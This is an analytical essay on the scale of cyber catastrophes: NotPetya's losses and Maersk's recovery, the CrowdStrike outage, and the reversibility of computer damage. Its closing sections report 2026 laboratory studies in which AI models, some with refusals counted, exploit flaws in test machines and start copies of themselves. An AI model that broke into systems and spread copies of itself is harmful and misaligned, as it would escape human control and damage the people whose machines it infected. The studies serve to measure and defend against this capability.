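In *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, Welburn and Strong (2021), the RAND researchers behind the range of $3 billion to $57 billion, also study losses that pass from one firm to another. The wide range is understandable, because a small change in how far losses spread in a model can change the total a great deal.

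The four-to-one ratio of secondary to direct losses matters more for the worst case than for NotPetya itself. Weaver and Paxson left secondary losses out of their 2004 estimate. Adding them at that ratio would raise their baseline from $52 billion to $260 billion and their higher case from $103 billion to about $515 billion, which is more than 1% of world output in that year. The ratio probably wouldn't hold in so large an outbreak. NotPetya stopped a few companies that many others depended on, while 50 million ruined machines would include those of many customers, whose downtime the model already counts. Still, direct losses alone are a poor basis for confidence in the damage ceiling.

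### The figure for Ukraine

Ukraine was the target, yet it seems to have suffered only a small part of the financial loss. Johansmeyer estimates in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* that Ukraine lost up to $560 million. He started from Maschmeyer's statement that NotPetya reduced Ukraine's 2017 output by about 0.5%. Maschmeyer took the figure from the Ukrainian news outlet Hromadske, which cited an Associated Press article that Johansmeyer could no longer find. In that article, Ukraine's finance minister, Oleksandr Danyliuk, apparently gave 0.5% as his boldest assumption.

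So a minister's upper limit, given without a published method, became a point estimate in an academic article. Johansmeyer thinks the true loss could have been as low as $200 million. Oleksandr Kardakov, the founder of a Ukrainian security company, said that the worm had stopped a third of the economy for three days and cost more than $400 million. His figures are consistent with each other, since a third of the economy for three days equals one full day's output, or about $450 million if the year has 250 working days. This calculation assumes that nobody caught up on the lost work later.

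Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the antivirus company ESET as saying that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. ESET was probably counting infected computers, not financial losses, since Maschmeyer puts a similar share of the worm's targets, 75%, in Ukraine. If three-quarters of the infected machines were in Ukraine and $560 million of the $10 billion was lost there, the average loss per infected machine was about 50 times as high abroad. Wages alone can't explain so large a difference. Many of the foreign machines belonged to multinationals, and when those machines failed, work stopped elsewhere.

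### How Maersk recovered

Most accounts of what happened at Maersk, then the world's largest shipping company, come from WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). The computers on Maersk's ships kept working, but the company could not direct their cargo or accept new bookings, and the gates at its ports stayed shut, according to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018).

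Maersk had backups of almost all its individual servers, between three and seven days old, according to an article quoted by TimeMachineGo (2018). But it had no backup of its domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which system. Each of the roughly 150 controllers kept a full copy of the same records, so the company had treated them as backups for one another. This works well if a few fail, but NotPetya wiped them all at once, except for one in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack (Bekker, 2018).

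Andy Powell, Maersk's head of security, later told a conference that the surviving copy was in Maersk's office in Lagos, Nigeria, and that the company flew the server out in a first-class seat, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. The accounts give different countries, but the power cut is the same in each.

With those records, Maersk's staff could rebuild the rest. They reinstalled about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, according to Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*, and meanwhile moved cargo by hand where they could. Maersk's computers ran its ports, so their failure also stopped cranes and lorries. The whole episode cost Maersk between $5,000 and $6,000 per machine, about five or six times Weaver and Paxson's baseline. At $6,000 per machine, damage to 50 million machines would cost $300 billion, still below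 the threshold.

Recovery was slower in some places where an outage could endanger people. Heritage Valley, the Pennsylvania hospital group, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. The Department of Justice called this a threat to public health, but its announcement mentions no deaths.

### Why the worm did not reach further

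NotPetya stayed small because it depended on one supplier and had little ability to spread between organisations over the open Internet. Companies with no link to Ukraine were mostly safe, even if their defences were weak.

That limit came from the attackers' choice of supplier. Russian intelligence later broke into SolarWinds, an American software company, and gained access to 18,000 organisations through it. Healey (2022) notes in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's “Subversion Trilemma”* that the intruders used this access in only a little over a hundred of them. They wanted secrets, and a wiper would have ended their access. A state that wanted destruction could have put a wiper into a similar update and started with far more victims than NotPetya had.

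Separation between networks also helped, though less than it first seems. Companies that do business together do not usually give each other access to all their computers, so Maersk's customers suffered delays but did not get the worm from Maersk. Within a company there was often no such barrier. Columbia SIPA's (2022) teaching case on Maersk presents segmentation and a data recovery plan as the two main lessons. Better segmentation might have confined the outbreak to Maersk's Ukrainian office, but it would not have protected the firms that relied on Maersk, because they lost money even though their own computers kept working.

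Those firms also drew on their cash reserves and borrowed from their banks, so they could keep investing and employing people. This kind of protection depends on most of the economy continuing to work, and it would have helped much less if the same worm had disabled the banks.

Manual work also limited the damage, most clearly in Sandworm's earlier attacks on the Ukrainian power grid. In December 2015 the group cut off electricity to 230,000 people, and staff restored it within six hours by switching to manual control. A year later it cut power to part of Kyiv, and the operator restored it in 75 minutes. Soviet-era equipment made this easier. A newer grid might have no manual controls, or nobody trained to use them.

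Luck may have been the least important limit on NotPetya's damage, though it gets the most attention in accounts of the worm. Without the power cut, Maersk would have had to reconstruct its records from whatever it could find, which could have taken much longer. But even if Maersk had lost ten times as much, the worldwide total would have risen by less than $3 billion, so luck of this kind can't explain why 65 countries together lost only $10 billion.

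### Restraint or loss of control

The attackers might have limited NotPetya's spread on purpose. They first released it through a Ukrainian program and apparently tried to confine it to internal networks. A worm that also searched the open Internet would have infected many more machines, as WannaCry had just demonstrated.

There is better evidence that the attackers lost control of the worm. ESET's researchers concluded that Sandworm had underestimated how well it would spread. Its victims included Rosneft, Russia's state-owned oil company. ESET also thinks the attackers hadn't expected Intellect Services to send out a clean update of M.E.Doc shortly before the attack. The consequences for Russia were considerable, since the United States imposed sanctions on the GRU's leadership and later charged its officers. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" (Sobczak, 2018,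 *White House pins ‘reckless’ cyberattack on Russia*).

A third reading is that Russia also targeted foreign companies, to show them the danger of doing business in Ukraine. Maschmeyer considers this plausible but finds little evidence for it. It also fits poorly with the damage to Rosneft.

The attackers most likely limited where the worm would start, expected national borders to contain it, and did not consider how company networks cross those borders. They showed no restraint in the payload, which did irreversible damage. Even if they had intended to spare foreigners, that would have made little difference once the worm was running. This weakens any general claim that states can be trusted to keep such weapons within bounds.

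States have taken more care in other operations, such as Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its makers limited how many computers each infected USB stick could infect, set a date after which the worm would stop spreading, and had the payload act only on equipment configured like the machinery at the Natanz plant. Stuxnet still spread far beyond Natanz, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in 2010. The limit on the payload worked better than the limits on spread, and most infected computers suffered no sabotage.

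The United States also used cyberattacks to try to disrupt North Korean missile tests. According to the Cato Institute, these attacks failed to stop the missile programme but avoided escalation. The United States presumably chose this method partly to avoid escalation, and a worm that spread without limit would have defeated that purpose.

### Maschmeyer's three-way trade-off

Maschmeyer offers a more general explanation. A hacker has to find a flaw in a system that someone else designed, exploit it unnoticed, and keep control long enough to cause the intended effect. If the victims notice too early, they can remove the intruder. This need for secrecy, he argues, forces a trade-off between three things:

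- speed, the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect;
- intensity, which combines the severity of the harm to each target with the number of targets;
- control over the target systems and over what happens to them.

"The Subversive Trilemma" argues that an attacker who improves the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation usually loses some of the other two. Working quickly leaves less time to study the target, which leads to mistakes. Reaching more systems raises the chance that somebody will notice the attack and that it will spread to systems the attacker didn't mean to hit. Stuxnet was intense and fairly well controlled, but it took about five years to develop. The paper tests the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine.

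| Operation | Development time | Effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Disrupted the commission's computers | Staff restored them from backups within about 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Power returned within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power to part of Kyiv | Power returned in 75 minutes |
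| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on a very large number of machines | Spread to 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Encrypted data at about 200 targets | Victims could recover their data |

NotPetya fits the theory well. Sandworm gained speed and scale by using a simple design that spread automatically, but lost control of the worm. BadRabbit shared most of NotPetya's code but did little harm. It spread only when people clicked on a fake software update, and its encryption was reversible.

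The comparison with BadRabbit has weaknesses. By Maschmeyer's dates, Sandworm began work on BadRabbit in September 2016, three months before it began on NotPetya, so the longer development can't have been wholly a response to NotPetya's failures. Also, 65% of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is strange for the better-controlled operation. The theory is also hard to refute with only five cases. Maschmeyer attributes the failure in 2014 to haste and the failures of the power grid attacks to excessive ambition, but an operation that failed for an unrelated reason would probably fit one of these explanations too.

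Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, accepts the trade-off but disputes how much it explains. He points out that wartime bomber crews also had to balance speed, intensity and control, so the trade-off is not unique to secret operations. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that a bomb has the same explosive power whether or not the enemy expects it, while a hacker loses the weapon as soon as the victim repairs the flaw. This is a good answer for a carefully planned intrusion, but a weaker one for a worm like Slammer or NotPetya, which needs secrecy only until its release because it does most of its damage before anyone can respond.

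Many operations may also be slow simply because of how they are managed. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency, and so takes weeks or months to do work that could take hours. If so, different management would remove part of the trade-off.

Healey's most important objection is that researchers have concentrated too much on attacks against single targets. He thinks NotPetya's success shows how much more an attack can do when it reaches many victims through one flaw or one supplier. He adds that new technology, including AI, has often helped attackers more than defenders. Maschmeyer expects defenders to gain as well, and thinks better technology might change the trade-off without removing it. He also argues that a larger attack is not necessarily more useful. An attack that shuts down the Internet would hurt the attacker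 too, and he asks what goal it would serve "except for creating mayhem".

Maschmeyer asks whether cyber operations help states achieve their aims. Losing control of them makes them less useful for that, but not less destructive. NotPetya did the most damage of his five cases because nobody controlled it. The trade-off therefore helps to explain why states have rarely released such worms, but an attacker who wanted mayhem, or didn't care where the damage fell, would lose nothing by giving up control.

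### Why states have seldom tried

Two earlier sceptics reached similar conclusions about the value of these attacks. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), Thomas Rid argued that no known computer attack had met all parts of the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's description of war as force used for a political purpose, and that what people called cyber war was sabotage, espionage or subversion. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke argued that most damage done through a network is temporary, so a country gains little and angers its enemy unless it uses the interruption to do something lasting, usually with soldiers.

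Rid's argument is mainly about the definition of war, and a worm could cause a trillion dollars of damage without meeting that definition. Lucas Kello, whom Maschmeyer discusses as a leading opponent of the sceptics, argues that computer attacks have widened the range of harm states can do while formally at peace. Richard Harknett and Max Smeets think that a series of operations can shift the balance of power without military violence. Healey agrees that judging each attack separately may hide their combined effect.

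The record in Ukraine favours the sceptics so far. Russia took Crimea with unmarked troops and local proxies, and Maschmeyer found no evidence that hacking contributed. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, all the computer attacks on Ukraine from 2013 to 2020 may have cost the country only about $720 million, mostly from NotPetya. Ukraine did not change its policy towards the European Union. Gartzke's argument fits NotPetya particularly well, because the companies were soon trading again even though much of the erased data was permanently lost.

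Healey argues that states have held back because the stakes were low. Writing five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he warned that a government afraid of collapse might take greater risks. Johansmeyer's list, which runs to the end of 2024, partly tests this. It contains no state operation after NotPetya, so he found none with losses of $800 million in almost three years of war. By then, Russia was using missiles against Ukrainian power stations and had less need of a worm. The absence of a second NotPetya is therefore good evidence that states usually have better options, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't build something worse.

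## The CrowdStrike outage and how fast computer damage is repaired

In July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines in little more than an hour. Unlike NotPetya, which also disabled many computers at once, the update did not destroy data, and no attacker was trying to prevent repairs. The outage therefore gives some idea of how much damage mass failure causes by itself.

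### A 78-minute mistake

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), Falcon was built to take 20 inputs and the update supplied 21, so the program tried to read memory outside its permitted range and Windows crashed. The company released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27. Machines that were offline throughout those 78 minutes were not affected.

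Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to large organisations that provide essential services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that airlines cancelled thousands of flights, some factories and ports closed briefly, and banks, US government systems and emergency services in several countries had trouble.

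Withdrawing the update didn't help machines that had already installed it. They kept crashing, so technicians generally couldn't repair them over the network. Someone had to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, three days into the outage.

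By 24 July, the number of Falcon's Windows installations online was more than 97% of what it had been the week before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to full recovery. But both percentages include machines that never crashed, which makes the repair look faster than it was. If only a third of the installations had crashed, for example, the 3% still missing on 24 July would have been 9% of the affected machines.

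Tully and his co-authors independently measured the disruption at hospitals. They were already scanning American hospital networks from outside to detect ransomware attacks, and on 19 July they found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the services whose outages they timed, 58% recovered within six hours and 8% were down for more than 48 hours. At least 239 of the disrupted services were directly related to patient care, including access to health records and fetal monitoring. The scans couldn't show whether CrowdStrike caused every failure or whether any patients were harmed.

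### What the outage cost

Two firms that model cyber risk estimated the loss, Cyence at $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion, and Parametrix at $5.4 billion. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the Parametrix figure covers only the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and cites worldwide estimates of up to $10 billion. The table divides each total by 8.5 million machines.

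| Estimate | Total | Per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cyence, low | $1bn | $118 |
| Cyence, best | $1.7bn | $200 |
| Cyence, high | $3bn | $353 |
| Parametrix, Fortune 500 only | $5.4bn | $635 |
| Highest worldwide estimate | $10bn | $1,176 |

Johansmeyer uses $1.7 billion as the total loss, mainly because insurers expected to pay between $300 million and $1.5 billion. He believes that in other recent events, such as the MOVEit data theft, the total loss was not far above the insured loss. His argument is reasonable, though it relies partly on private conversations with insurers. If insurance instead covered about 10% of the total loss, as one study of the market suggests, an insured loss of $500 million would imply a total of $5 billion, close to the Parametrix figure.

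His other reason, given in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, is weaker. Johansmeyer calls the higher figure unrealistic because it would make the outage costlier than WannaCry. That assumes the estimate for WannaCry is sound and that a faulty update can't cost more than a worm. He also treats $5.4 billion as a worldwide total. According to This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages*, Delta Air Lines claims to have lost $500 million, which would be 29% of the lower figure of $1.7 billion. Delta is suing CrowdStrike, so it has a reason to claim a large loss, but even half that amount would be a surprisingly large share for one airline.

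Weaver and Paxson estimated that a worst-case worm would cost $1,040 per machine, but $460 of that was for lost data and damaged hardware, which the CrowdStrike outage mostly did not cause. The remaining $580, for restoration and downtime, is about $1,050 in 2024 dollars at the 3% annual inflation that Johansmeyer uses. The outage cost between a fifth and three-fifths of that amount per machine if its total cost was between $1.7 billion and $5.4 billion.

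Weaver and Paxson's estimate counts the value of the work each computer's user lost, while the CrowdStrike totals include business losses such as Delta's cancelled flights. Including those losses should have made the outage's cost per machine higher, but it was lower, probably because the machines were repaired quickly.

Even a much larger outage of the same kind might stay below catastrophic scale. Microsoft's figures imply that there are at least 850 million Windows machines worldwide. If all of them had failed for as long as the machines of CrowdStrike's customers did, with a loss of $200 to $635 per machine, the total would have been $170 billion to $540 billion. The average loss per machine might have been lower because many of them are in homes, or much higher because every organisation would have needed help at once.

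### The reversibility argument

Johansmeyer attributes the modest cost of computer disasters to their reversibility, meaning how far people can undo the damage by restoring software and data, without physical rebuilding. *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* (Johansmeyer, 2023) sets out the idea and compares the 2021 cyber attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator, with a missile strike on the Syvash wind farm in Ukraine.

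Losses grow for as long as important systems stay out of use. After a storm, repair crews have to reach each broken object, often through debris, and replace it with a part that has been manufactured and transported. In 2021, Hurricane Ida wrecked 5,261 transformers, over 22,000 power poles and about 26,000 stretches of power line, as Johansmeyer (2024) notes in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*. Software can be copied, so thousands of organisations can restore the same program at the same time without waiting for a factory. Losses therefore stop growing sooner than after a storm, and Johansmeyer thinks this has created an upper limit on the cost of computer disasters.

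The CrowdStrike outage supports this, except that most repairs were not remote, because people had to handle millions of machines one by one. But the machines were intact, the roads were clear, and every technician could follow the same short instructions, so organisations' own staff could work in parallel.

Restoring a computer prevents further harm from the outage but doesn't undo the harm already done. A hospital that gets its records back after two days has still delayed treatment for two days. Being able to restore machines can limit the harm from each failure, but it doesn't change how many machines fail.

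Johansmeyer supports the argument by comparing total losses. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion from 1998 to 2021, nearly 14 times the total for the computer events on the list he had compiled by 2024. Reversibility may not be the main reason for this gap, because storms and earthquakes happen every year, whereas few people have released a worm designed to do great damage. He also points out that WannaCry reached about 150 countries and cost $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian hit mainly Florida and the Carolinas and cost around $100 billion. That difference is partly due to luck, because WannaCry might have cost several times as much if Hutchins hadn't registered the domain that acted as its off-switch on the first day.

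In *There's one key advantage when it comes to cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer (2023) expected computer attacks to account for less than 1% of insured losses from the war in Ukraine, while physical damage might reach $127 billion. Missile damage is harder to reverse, but Russia also put far more effort into its missile campaign, so here too the difference may not be due to reversibility alone.

### What blackouts add

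Blackouts make a better test because people lose electricity whether a storm or an attacker cuts the supply. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) compared three blackouts as part of a study of whether a cyber attack on a power grid could lead to riots.

| Blackout | People affected | Duration | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern US and Canada, 2003 | 50 million | At least 29 hours | Under $10bn |
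| Hurricane Ida, Louisiana, 2021 | More than a million households | Over a week | $27bn–$40bn, including storm damage |
| Cyber attack on Ukraine, 2015 | 230,000 | 1–6 hours | No estimate |

None of the three led to riots. After the 1977 blackout in New York, looting and unrest may have caused up to 80% of the economic damage, but Johansmeyer knows of no comparable case since. Most blackouts that last more than 100 hours follow natural disasters. Johansmeyer found that only eight of the 873 operations in a Council on Foreign Relations database destroyed data or sabotaged systems in the energy sector.

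He uses the 2003 blackout to criticise Lloyd's 2015 scenario, in which 93 million people lose power and losses reach at least $243 billion. He finds it hard to see how doubling the number of people affected could multiply the cost by more than 24. But by his own argument, losses also depend on how long the blackout lasts. In 2003 the loss was at most $200 per person over 29 hours, or about $165 a day. At that rate, adjusted to 2015 dollars, a blackout affecting 93 million people would cost $243 billion after about 11 days and $1 trillion after about six and a half weeks.

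These durations are not absurd for physical damage, since parts of Turkey had no electricity for two months after the 2023 earthquake. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an attacker who works only through computers could keep the power off for more than a week, which nobody has yet come close to doing. Johansmeyer concedes that no cyber attack has caused a large blackout, which limits his comparison, and that his cases are mostly American.

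### Harder conditions for repair

CrowdStrike's customers had almost ideal conditions for recovery because they had a known fault, a fix, intact data and no attacker. Worms and ransomware have removed some of these advantages, though mostly at individual organisations.

Erased data and backups are the most common problem. Maersk nearly lost the records it needed to rebuild its network, and ransomware criminals regularly try to destroy backups. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, hospitals that have to switch to emergency procedures after a successful attack use them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of $10 million. During the CrowdStrike outage, Tully and colleagues found 52 hospital organisations whose record systems stopped responding to scans, and the median outage among them was 5.1 hours. The first duration is more than a hundred times the second, although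 an average and a median aren't strictly comparable.

If losses rose in proportion to time, an outage a hundred times as long on the same 8.5 million machines would cost $170 billion to $540 billion. Losses would then reach $1 trillion with only two to six times as many machines. This estimate is probably too high, because companies find other ways to work. Maersk lost $5,000 to $6,000 per machine in a long recovery, while this calculation gives $20,000 to $64,000. Still, it shows that the limit on total damage may depend heavily on repair time.

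Forecasts for worms that damage data are lower. In 2025, GovAI, an AI policy research institute, surveyed security experts and forecasters. Its paper *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* reports that they expected annual losses in the tens of billions of dollars if AI gave many people the skill to develop elite exploits. But an expected annual loss is a poor estimate of the loss in the worst year, because it averages a possible disaster with many years of little damage.

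Attackers can also choose whether the damage is reversible. In C4ISRNET's *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (2018), Max Smeets, then a researcher at Stanford University, suggested that states might encrypt an enemy's data and restore it after an agreement, as ransomware criminals offer to do. NotPetya's makers instead encrypted disks without keeping a key.

Damage to firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer, would make recovery more like repair after a storm. Bekker reported that Weaver and Paxson examined seven common types of computer and motherboards from two manufacturers, and found that a worm could overwrite the firmware on all of them in their default settings. In a third of cases the owner would have needed a new motherboard, according to a story circulated by Information Security News. Motherboards can't be distributed over a network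 as software can, so a large outbreak could exhaust the supply. The Chernobyl virus of 1998 attacked firmware, but no recent worm has done so on a comparable scale.

Damage to industrial equipment is rarer still. Stuxnet damaged about a thousand centrifuges, all in one country's nuclear programme, according to Ifri, a French foreign policy institute. Johansmeyer's only example of physical damage from an ordinary criminal attack is the ransomware attack on Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. But a factory can stay closed even if its equipment is undamaged. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), a review of ransomware recovery in manufacturing, identifies nine ways recovery can fail, including when restored systems depend on others that are still down or when it is unclear whether the restored systems can be trusted.

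Sometimes a fault disables the systems that engineers need to repair it. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes an outage at Facebook in which a configuration error cut off access to the company's DNS servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, and prolonged the failure. Recovery from Google Cloud's 2025 outage began in less than an hour because engineers already had a way to withdraw the faulty change. Each failure was an accident at a single company, but many other businesses depend on a large cloud provider.

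Reinfection was a problem on a much larger scale in the Morris and Slammer outbreaks, which both ended because defenders could close the flaws. If no fix existed, a restored machine could fail again as soon as it reconnected, and its owner would have to leave it offline or lose it repeatedly. No destructive worm has yet kept a large number of machines in that position.

Recovery has been tested least against an attacker who interferes with it. In April 2022, Russian hackers tried to cut power to about two million people in Ukraine with malware that included tools to obstruct restoration. The attack failed, so nobody knows how long the blackout would have lasted. Johansmeyer thinks a blackout of a week or more is unlikely, partly because people can repair software faster than the physical damage from a storm like Ida. But unlike a storm that has passed, an attacker who still has access can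 undo the repairs.

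## AI-driven worms in laboratory tests

Slammer could not reinfect a patched server because the worm exploited only one flaw. An adaptive worm uses an AI model to choose its method for each target, so patching one flaw may not keep it out. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested such worms, or parts of them, on machines they had set up for the purpose.

A year earlier, in 2025, *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested five advanced AI models on 201 tasks that a model might have to do to copy itself without help, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. The models managed parts of the process but could not yet complete all of it.

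### Seven days on a vulnerable network

A team led from the University of Toronto and supervised by Papernot built the most complete of the three worms. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ran on an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The model needs only one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The worm can install the model on any infected machine with a suitable GPU, and infected machines without one send their queries to machines running the model. No AI company can therefore stop the worm by closing an account.

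The test network had 33 virtual machines (simulated computers) running many versions of Linux and Windows. They stood in for servers, office computers and small Internet-connected devices. The researchers gave each machine at least one known flaw or common mistake, such as a default password. The flaws included the one WannaCry had used. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, each time releasing it from a single machine and leaving it alone for seven days.

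On average, the worm identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies on 20.4. The paper describes the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but they are 70% of its 33 machines. The 73.8% figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, which is the share of identified flaws that the worm exploited.

Single attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time. About two-thirds of the failures came from errors in the attack code, after the model had found the flaw and chosen a suitable method. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of completing a whole attack, from finding the flaw to starting a new copy, at about 37%. At that rate, three attempts per copy are enough on average to keep an outbreak growing. The Toronto worm reached most of the network because its copies kept retrying machines after failed attempts.

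The worm still depended on skilled people. Its model made too many mistakes when it tried to install new copies unaided, so the researchers wrote tools for that step, and installation then succeeded 88% of the time. They also divided each attack into stages and gave the model only the information it needed at each stage. They have withheld many of these details, and a criminal would have to do similar work to build an equivalent worm.

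### Why one patch is no longer enough

An adaptive worm's vulnerable population includes every machine with any flaw that its model can exploit. Suppose the model can exploit *n* flaws, and each is present on a share *v* of machines, independently of the others. The share of machines with at least one of them is then

*s* = 1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*

If 20 flaws were each present on 5% of machines, independently of one another, an adaptive worm that could exploit any of them could enter 64% of machines. If every owner patched one of the flaws, the share would fall only to 62%, whereas the same patch would stop a worm that relied on that flaw alone. In practice, flaws tend to occur together on badly maintained machines, so the adaptive worm's share would be smaller than 64%, but one patch would still make little difference.

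Patches don't fix weak passwords or careless settings, so owners have to find and correct these themselves. The Toronto worm identified them about as often as it identified known software flaws. It also spread between different operating systems, which weakens the protection that Geer and his co-authors expected from a mixture of software.

The researchers also tested the worm on three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three machines, it needed only one document containing public instructions for exploiting the flaw. The researchers supplied this information, so the test did not show whether the worm could have found it on the open Internet. Still, new flaws could keep adding vulnerable machines during an outbreak, especially since owners often take weeks to patch.

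Patching still protects a machine if its owner closes every flaw the worm can exploit. Nobody patched any machines during the Toronto runs, so the runs did not test whether the worm could find a second way into a machine after a patch closed the first. Guan and colleagues say that surviving copies can reinfect cleaned machines.

### Five days instead of ten minutes

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. That is about 700 times as long as Slammer took to reach more than 90% of a far larger population.

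Slammer's infections doubled every few seconds at first, while the Toronto worm's rose in roughly a straight line and then slowed as the easier targets ran out. More copies did not produce proportionally faster growth. One possible reason is that all the copies in all the runs shared only 30 GPUs.

This sharing may also have made the five-day figure too low, because the worm never had to start a model on a newly infected machine during the main runs. Doing so would have taken time and sometimes failed. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

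On a real network, the worm would also encounter many machines it could not enter. Slammer lost only a tiny fraction of a second on each failed attempt, but an adaptive worm can use many queries on one. If only one machine in ten had a usable flaw, and the worm spent as long on failed attempts as on successful ones, each infection might take roughly ten times as long.

If defenders noticed the worm, five days would give them time to disconnect machines and repair the most exposed ones. But the typical company took ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report. The Toronto worm would probably have been easier to detect than most intruders, because its makers included no means of hiding it.

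An attacker might avoid the delay by combining the two kinds of worm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* suggests that ordinary code could handle routine steps and an AI model could take over when something unexpected happened. Such a worm could spread quickly among machines that share a flaw. Patching that flaw would stop the fast spread, but the model could keep looking for other ways in. None of the three groups tested this combination.

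People can also use AI to write a conventional worm, which needs no model once it is running. Such a worm would spread as fast as older ones, and AI would ease a different limit, the shortage of people able to write a very good worm. In GovAI's small 2025 pilot survey, respondents' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made elite skills widely available.

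### Copying the model to a new machine

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, focused on whether a model could break into a machine and start a working copy of itself there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) counted a run as successful only if the new copy answered questions. The table gives the results for their first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

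| Model | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
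| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |

The Qwen models are open-weight, and the number before the B in their names is their size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The GPT and Claude models run on their makers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. Their results therefore measure skill at the task, not self-replication. Leaving out refusals is reasonable for the open-weight models, because an attacker can train them further to stop refusing, but less so for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time and whose maker can also block users.

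In a separate test, the researchers put machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine. It broke into the second and started a copy of itself there, and the copies spread to the third and fourth in the same way. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes, and each used a different flaw.

That was a single successful chain. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though the targets also differed between steps. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce another. If each attempt took an hour, 17 would take less than a day, so a low success rate alone would slow the spread but not stop it.

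The shortage of targets would be a much greater obstacle. Every target in the test had a suitable GPU, one easy flaw and no defences. Each target's web application also held login details that gave access to the whole machine. The instructions named the target, so the model did not have to search for it. On the Internet, few servers have such GPUs, and only some of those have a usable flaw. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would probably be the main difficulty.

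The Toronto design partly avoids this limit by letting copies of the worm on ordinary machines use a model running on an infected GPU machine. But those copies then depend on the few machines that can run a model, which were only five of the 33 on the test network. If defenders found and disconnected all such machines, the other copies would have no model to direct them unless the worm could reach one elsewhere.

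### Cheap devices and very large models

Cheap household devices are far more numerous than GPU servers and often have poor security. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic (2026) asked whether a worm could carry a model from one such device to another. They expect such a worm to be hard to shut down but slow to spread, with the number of copies taking days to double.

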